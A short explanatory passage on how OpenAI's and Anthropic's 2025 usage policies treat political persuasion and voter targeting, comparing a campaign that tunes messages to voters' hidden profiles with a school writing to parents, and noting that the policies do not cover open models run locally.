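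Developers set their own limits, and these change often. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services for political campaigning, lobbying or manipulating people. Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 but still prohibited deceptive political uses and voter targeting. Both policies would bar a campaign from using the company's models to tune messages to voters' hidden profiles. A school that wrote to parents about uniforms would probably break neither policy, unless it deceived them. Neither policy applies to someone who runs another developer's open model on their own computers.
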